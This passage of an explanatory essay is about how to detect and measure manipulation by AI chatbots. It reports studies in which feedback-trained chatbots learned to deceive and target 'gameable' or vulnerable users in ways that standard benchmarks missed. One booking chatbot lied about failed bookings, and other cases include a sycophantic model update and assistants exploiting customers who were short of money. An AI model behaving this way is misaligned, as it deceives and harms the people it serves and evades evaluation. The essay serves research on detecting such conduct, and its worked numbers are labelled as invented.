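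The chatbot could learn which users were gameable without being told who was gullible. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers removed the notes about gullibility and made favourite colour the only difference between the two groups. The chatbot learned to treat people who liked red as gameable, and did so faster than it had with the original notes. In another test, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It made more mistakes, but it still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

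### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues then ran their trained models through public benchmarks, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language. One of the sycophancy tests checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. Training often made no difference to the scores, even when all the simulated users were gameable. When 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The benchmark questions contained no sign that the user was gameable, so they never triggered the manipulative behaviour.

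Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on the benchmarks, which made the problem harder to see. Having a second AI model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings only to learn to talk customers out of booking instead.

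These results come from simulated users, and some of the situations were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. Williams and colleagues did not claim to estimate how often this happens in real life. They found that the harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was about three times the size of the Llama model.

### Real users and current models

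A few months later, a similar failure occurred in a product with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of several changes in the update was to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal, which the company thinks probably amplified the problem. Its behaviour tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though some expert testers said it felt "slightly" off. The episode supports the claim that average user approval can hide a problem, but not the claim about targeting, because the sycophancy OpenAI described was general.

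*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week on Anthropic's Claude.ai by whether they could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because the AI confirmed a delusion. If each of those conversations had moved the user 40 points, the average over all conversations would have risen by 0.03 points. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them every day.

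The risk was higher when users seemed vulnerable, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. People in a crisis also ask different questions, so this does not establish that Claude treated vulnerable people differently. Some of what the researchers counted was not manipulation, since users often sought the validation they received. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. Williams and colleagues had built the same incentive into their simulation.

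Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on prompts designed to provoke this behaviour. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 replies to each prompt and let the preference model choose the best. Its choices were about as likely to be harmful in this way as replies picked without it. This is better than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but the preference model did not discourage the behaviour either.

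To test whether a model treats vulnerable people differently, researchers should change nothing but the sign of vulnerability. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, with 15 models acting as companies' customer-service assistants. They first recorded which of two options a model recommended, then instructed it to get the customer to take the other one. In one example, an airline customer had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Each customer message came in two versions that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now."

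Their measure of targeting has the same form as the persuasive effect:

targeting = (V₂ − V₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

V₁ is the percentage of replies to vulnerable customers that use the customer's situation to push the option without the company's instruction, and V₂ is the percentage with it. C₁ and C₂ are the same percentages for the other customers, since an assistant can use their situations too, for example by telling someone with plenty of money that they may as well pay for an upgrade. Suppose the instruction raises the percentage from 2% to 20% for customers short of money and from 1% to 9% for the others. Targeting is then 18 − 8, or 10 percentage points.

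In the nine open models, the real figure was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for anxiety. Twelve of the 15 models exploited at least one of the two. The newest Gemini model did this most, by around 20 points for each. But GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers who were short of money less than those who were not, and GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the company's option. Surprisingly, customers who said they did not understand the product were slightly safer than those who said they did.

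These assistants were told to sell, whereas the models trained by Williams and colleagues learned from ratings alone to target people. Jiang and colleagues measured only what the assistants wrote, not whether customers followed the advice. So current models can single out vulnerable people, and ratings from real users can reward the kind of reply that harms them. But none of these studies shows a commercial model learning from its real users to manipulate a small group of them, or measures how far such a group's beliefs moved.

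A model can also harm a few people while treating everyone the same. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge rate the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge rated the advice about 5 out of 7 when it had no information about the user, and about 3 when it was told that the same advice was going to someone highly vulnerable. Comparing the replies a model gives different people would miss this problem, so researchers also need to look at how the same reply affects each of them.

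### Reporting more than the average

A persuasion study can report how many people in each group moved by at least 10, 20 or 40 points, as well as the average. The control group's figures matter because some people move a long way by chance. If random drift follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 2.3% of the control group will move 40 points or more towards the charge. Among users of the chatbot that manipulates 2% of people, about 3.2% will, because drift will leave roughly half of the manipulated users beyond the 40-point mark.

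*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports its results partly by sorting changes of belief into categories the researchers defined, and it found no change in 22.1% of cases. The same kind of count showed that debunking produced more large shifts than bunking, although the average shifts were similar.

Nobody can observe a chatbot's effect on any one person. But *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) shows how researchers can use random assignment to estimate a range for the proportion of people for whom the effect exceeds any chosen threshold. Researchers can try many thresholds without increasing the risk of a false positive. The method estimates how many people the chatbot moved, but doesn't identify them.

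To find out who was affected, researchers have to compare subgroups, which they should choose before they see the data. The next table shows how this changes the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the chatbot that moves 2% of people by 40 points.

| What the researchers test | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| Average shift of everyone | About 20,000 |
| Share of people who move 40 points or more | About 9,200 |
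| Average shift in one subgroup, a tenth of the population, that includes all the susceptible people | About 260, chosen from 2,600 |
| The same subgroup, as one of 20 that the researchers test | About 4,900 |

Naming the right subgroup helps so much because the average effect within it is 8 points instead of 0.8. In the last row, the researchers don't know which subgroup matters, so they have to recruit from all of them and set a stricter standard for each test. If the chatbot affected nobody, testing 20 unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false positive 64% of the time.

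According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), subgroup analyses in clinical trials designed to detect an overall effect have too few people, test too many things, and tend to produce findings that later trials don't confirm. Detecting a difference between two halves of a sample takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, so failing to find differences between people is weak evidence that there are none. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found no trait that significantly changed how sycophancy affected its participants. This is some evidence against the idea that only a gullible few are at risk, but it would not rule out 2% of people being susceptible.

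Researchers can also use an algorithm to search for subgroups. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the paper on bunking and debunking, used a causal forest, which searches for combinations of characteristics that go with larger effects. Its experiments had no control group, so it could estimate only the difference between the effects of bunking and debunking on each kind of person, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. Findings like these need testing on new participants, but a search may be the only way to find a group that nobody would think to name, such as people who like red.

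Comparing how a model behaves towards susceptible people and others is much easier, because researchers can write the messages themselves, as Jiang and colleagues did, and can send thousands of matched pairs to a model without recruiting anyone. The results depend on how well the messages imitate real people and on the judges who label the replies. In that study, the two AI judges agreed well on whether a reply pushed an option (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on whether it exploited the customer's situation (0.60).

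### Attempts that fail

Even a complete record of who changed their mind, and by how much, will miss manipulation that doesn't work. If a chatbot tells a thousand people that their neighbours secretly support the congestion charge and nobody believes it, the effect is zero for every person, but the chatbot still tried to deceive them. This is a practical concern, since instructing a model to use manipulative cues often added nothing to its effect in Akbulut and colleagues' studies.

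Finding manipulation by reading transcripts can take far fewer people than measuring its effect. If a chatbot tries to manipulate 2% of its users, someone who reads 149 randomly chosen conversations has a 95% chance of finding at least one attempt. For something as rare as the severe distortions on Claude.ai, they would need to read about 3,900. Both figures assume that the reader recognises an attempt on sight and that the sample includes the kind of people the chatbot targets. The second assumption may not hold for paid volunteers discussing an assigned topic, who may never tell a chatbot that they are frightened or short of money.

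## What a persuasion study must also measure

Reading transcripts can uncover manipulation that ratings miss, but a transcript does not show whether a tactic changed anyone's mind, so a study needs transcripts and ratings from the same conversations. Researchers have tried most of the measurements in the next table, but none of the experiments described so far combined them all. An "arm" is a group of participants who get the same treatment.

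| Measurement | Question it answers | Result that points to manipulation | Innocent explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim accuracy and omissions | Did the chatbot tell the truth, including the facts against its side? | Many false claims, or a slanted choice of true ones | The model made honest errors, or the fact-checker's sources lean one way |
| Arm without evidence | How much of the effect needs facts and reasons? | Most of the effect remains | People defer to an AI they have good reason to trust |
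| Reversed side | Can the chatbot move people as far the other way? | It can, on a question with a clear answer | The answer is less clear than the researchers think |
| Accuracy-constrained arm | How much of the effect needs falsehoods? | The effect collapses | The instruction made the chatbot hedge or stop arguing |
| Non-manipulative comparison arm | How far would a fair account of both sides move the same people? | The chatbot moves them much further, or the opposite way | An honest advocate also moves people further than a balanced account |
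| Manipulative cues | Did the chatbot use tactics such as guilt or false urgency? | Cues are common, especially with vulnerable people | Some warnings are justified, and coders mislabel them |
| Intent disclosure | Does the effect need people not to know the aim? | Disclosure weakens misleading arguments much more than honest ones | Listeners discount anyone who takes a side |
| Awareness | Do people know how far the conversation moved them? | They think it hardly moved them when it moved them a long way | People forget where they heard a good reason |
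| Later endorsement | Do people keep the new view once they know everything? | Most of the shift disappears | People back away from any view that a machine gave them |
| Distribution of shifts | Did a few people move much further than the rest? | A susceptible few account for much of the effect | Those people had the most to learn |

### An invented study with a 10-point shift

Suppose researchers test a chatbot that argues for a congestion charge, with 1,000 people in each arm (all numbers here are invented). The persuasive effect is 10 points compared with a chat about pets. If individual changes have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the plausible range for the effect is roughly 8 to 12. The researchers can claim that the conversation raised support by about 10 points, but they cannot yet claim anything about how it did so.

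The researchers start with the transcripts, which they already have. A typical conversation contains 20 checkable claims, and fact-checkers find 28% of them false, or between five and six. To measure omissions, a panel of supporters and opponents lists the eight facts that matter most, four on each side, before anyone reads a transcript. The chatbot mentions, on average, 3.5 of the four favourable facts and 0.4 of the four unfavourable ones. From this, the researchers can claim that it misinformed people and gave them a slanted picture. They don't know whether the false claims persuaded people, or whether anyone intended them.

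Coders also find at least one manipulative cue in 24% of the replies. Akbulut and colleagues found cues in 30.3% of replies when they told the model to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal. Yet on public policy, they found no significant difference between these two conditions in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, and maligning other people was correlated with more, though the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. A count of cues is therefore evidence that the chatbot tried these tactics, but not that they worked.

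The researchers next add an arm in which the same chatbot must make only accurate claims, and its effect falls to 3 points. Coders find that it still argued for the charge in 96% of conversations, so refusals explain little of the drop. The researchers can then claim that most of the original effect depended on the freedom to make false claims, as it did when Costello and colleagues required a chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories to make only true claims.

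Comparing an AI with human persuaders does not show whether the AI manipulated people. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents invented plausible statistics for personalised debates and shifted people's positions more than ordinary human arguments did. The invented statistics may explain the advantage, but so could personalisation or the AI's fluency.

A study arm in which the chatbot gives no evidence also has an effect of 3 points. The researchers may claim that about 7 points depended on what the chatbot presented as facts and reasons, whether true or invented.

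When the researchers have the chatbot argue the opposite side, it lowers support by 9 points. They can claim that the side it argued for determined which way people moved, and that it could move them almost equally far in either direction. An honest advocate might do the same on a policy with good arguments on both sides.

The researchers add a comparison group, in which a chatbot presents the best case for each side using material that both camps have approved. Support rises by 2 points in this group, about 8 points less than with the persuasive chatbot. That gap is a reason to suspect manipulation but not proof of it, since advocacy usually moves people further than a balanced account does.

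A study's result also depends on what the control group sees. In Akbulut and colleagues' health studies, the control group read cards that looked like focus group reviews and were unusually persuasive. People who talked with the model that had only a covert goal were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read those cards. A researcher who saw only that result might conclude that the model was harmless, when the cards' persuasiveness may explain it. Giving the control group a conversation of the same length avoids this problem.

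Telling people the chatbot's aim beforehand reduces its effect from 10 points to 4. The researchers can claim that people resist more when they know the aim, but not that this is a sign of manipulation, because disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study halved the influence of a chatbot whose claims were almost all accurate.

After their second rating, participants also estimate how many points the conversation moved them. Their average answer is 3, which is about 7 points too low. Like Anthropic's analysts, they misjudge how much they were persuaded, but people also misjudge honest influence.

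### Asking people again when they know everything

Later endorsement means that people keep a new view after learning how they came to hold it. People who changed their minds for good reasons should usually still find those reasons convincing once they learn this.

A week after the conversation, the researchers divide the persuasion group and the control group in half at random. They send one half of each the chatbot's instructions, a fact-check of its claims and the strongest arguments it left out. The other halves receive the same material only after giving their final rating. The control group has to receive it as well, because reading it could change the views of people who never met the persuasive chatbot. Then

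endorsement = persuasive effect among the informed ÷ persuasive effect among the uninformed

After a week, 7 of the original 10 points remain among the uninformed and 1.4 among the informed, so endorsement is 1.4 ÷ 7, or 20%. The 5.6-point difference has a wide plausible range, about 2 to 9 points, because each group now has only 500 people. The researchers may claim that full information undid a good part of the shift, and probably most of it. Without the uninformed halves, they would have blamed the chatbot's methods for all 8.6 points of lost effect, although 3 came from ordinary fading.

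Endorsement can mislead in both directions. People may drop a sound opinion because they resent that it came from a machine, or keep one they were manipulated into because they have since found other reasons for it. A smoker may also thank a chatbot that scared her into quitting with an invented test result, but it still deceived her. Endorsement is therefore better evidence about outcome harm than about process harm.

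Measuring whether the effect lasts after participants learn how they were persuaded can take little extra work. Akbulut and colleagues ended their studies by explaining the experiment to participants in a video and a text, followed by a compulsory quiz. They could have asked for one more rating right after the quiz, although a rating a week later is better because people have had time to think.

Last, the researchers examine who was persuaded. Before collecting data, they had chosen to analyze one subgroup, the 10% of participants who were short of money. The effect is 37 points in this subgroup and 7 points among everyone else, for an overall average of 10. Cues appear in 60% of replies to the subgroup and 20% of replies to everyone else. The researchers can claim that the chatbot affected people short of money much more and used more of these tactics on them. The larger effect alone could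 have had an innocent explanation, such as the chatbot telling them about a real exemption for drivers on low incomes.

### Two complete sets of results

The next table puts these results beside those of another invented chatbot, which also raised support by 10 points.

| Measurement | Misleading chatbot | Honest chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 10 points | 10 points |
| False claims | 28% | 2% |
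| Key facts against its side that it mentioned, out of four | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Replies with a manipulative cue | 24% | 3% |
| Effect when it had to be accurate | 3 points | 9 points |
| Effect without evidence | 3 points | 3 points |
| Effect when arguing the other side | 9 points | 4 points |
| Effect of a balanced conversation | 2 points | 6 points |
| Effect when people knew its aim | 4 points | 6 points |
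| People's own estimate of the shift | 3 points | 7 points |
| Later endorsement | 20% | 90% |
| Effect on people short of money, and on others | 37 and 7 points | 10 and 10 points |

The misleading chatbot's results support a finding of manipulation. It deceived people, most of its effect depended on being free to deceive them, and much of the shift in their views disappeared when they learned what it had done.

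The honest chatbot's results support the conclusion that its general method was rational persuasion. Its effect depended on evidence, nearly all of which was accurate, and people mostly kept their new opinions after seeing the opposing case. But 2% of its claims were false, which is about 400 across 1,000 conversations, and one of those claims may have decided somebody's opinion.

### Why the shares need not add up

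The misleading chatbot's 10-point effect fell by 7 points when the chatbot had to be accurate, by 7 when it had no evidence and by 6 when people knew its aim. Reporting that inaccuracy explains 70% of the effect, evidence 70% and concealment 60% would be a mistake, because these shares add up to 200%.

Some of the overlap is obvious, since false claims are part of what the chatbot presents as evidence. But ingredients can also depend on each other. Suppose a false statistic adds 6 points, but only because people trust the chatbot. Removing the statistic or destroying that trust with a warning would each lower the effect by 6 points, so the same 6 points would be counted twice. Conversely, if a good argument and a moving story would each have produced the full 10 points alone, removing either one doesn't change the effect, so neither is counted.

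Researchers can find out by adding an arm that removes both ingredients:

overlap = loss without A + loss without B − loss without both

The overlap is 6 + 6 − 6, or 6 points, for the statistic and the trust, and 0 + 0 − 10, or −10 points, for the argument and the story. If the overlap is far from zero, there is no single correct way to divide the effect between the two ingredients.

### What to measure first

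Few researchers can afford all ten measurements. I would not weight them equally anyway, because some add no cost to the original study and some gave nearly the same result for both invented chatbots. This is their rough order of value for money.

1. Claim accuracy and omissions need no new participants, and they can reveal deception even when nobody changes their mind.
2. An accuracy-constrained arm shows whether the false claims mattered to the result.
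3. Later endorsement takes one more short survey, though some participants will not come back for it.
4. Manipulative cues also come free with the transcripts, but coders often disagree about them.
5. The distribution of shifts costs nothing to report. It says little unless the sample is large or the researchers named the right subgroup in advance.
6. The reversed side needs another arm and is most useful when the question has a known answer.
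7. A balanced comparison arm is valuable on questions of policy, but both camps have to agree on the material.
8. Awareness takes one question and mostly measures how well people know themselves.
9. Intent disclosure needs an arm, and honest chatbots also lose influence when people know their aim.
10. An arm without evidence cannot distinguish true evidence from false, so both invented chatbots scored 3 points.

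The order depends on what the researchers suspect. If they think a chatbot persuades through flattery and emotional pressure, the arm in which it offers no evidence should go near the top of the list, because most of the effect would remain there.

### How the rules treat size

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, but a large persuasive effect is not enough to bring a system under the ban. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distorted behaviour must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

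Under the European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the loss of a person's ability to decide freely must be substantial. The words "material", "appreciably" and "significant" do not refer to points on an opinion scale. The Commission borrows the idea of an "average" person from consumer law, where it is not a statistical test, so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of people changed their behaviour. The effect need not have happened yet, as long as it is likely.

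The Commission's guidelines exempt lawful persuasion. A persuader who is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information and helps people evaluate it may also appeal to their emotions. The Commission adds that accurate information can mislead through its presentation, so finding no factual errors would not rule out manipulation. Its description of persuasion as aligning the interests of both sides is less convincing, because a fundraiser can make an honest appeal that benefits only the charity.

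The invented misleading chatbot would probably fall outside this ban. It used deceptive techniques, but a 10-point rise in support for a congestion charge is unlikely to count as significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which the ban doesn't cover because temporary discomfort is not significant harm. If the misleading chatbot had sold ruinous loans to people it knew to be in debt, the case against it would be much stronger. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The Commission's guidelines are not binding. Other laws, such as those on misleading commercial practices, don't require significant harm.

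Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation refers to the size of the effect. The company's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. In September 2025, Google added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the category and ties it to large-scale harm. Google DeepMind (2026) had called the level "exploratory" in March.

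A threshold for potential damage should include the size of the persuasive effect, but a test of size alone would treat the two invented chatbots as equals. A better test would compare how far the model moves people when told to manipulate them with how far it moves them by honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, came close to this with their two sets of instructions. The explicit instructions to use manipulative cues led more people to strengthen their existing view on finance, but not on public policy. The team counts cues because researchers can reliably record a model's behaviour before its release, when the harm it will do is still unknown.

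In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and left the subject to its usage rules and misuse investigations. The framework had previously graded models by how persuasive they were compared with people. Those grades did not test for manipulation, but dropping them removed a reason to examine the methods of any model that scored unusually high.
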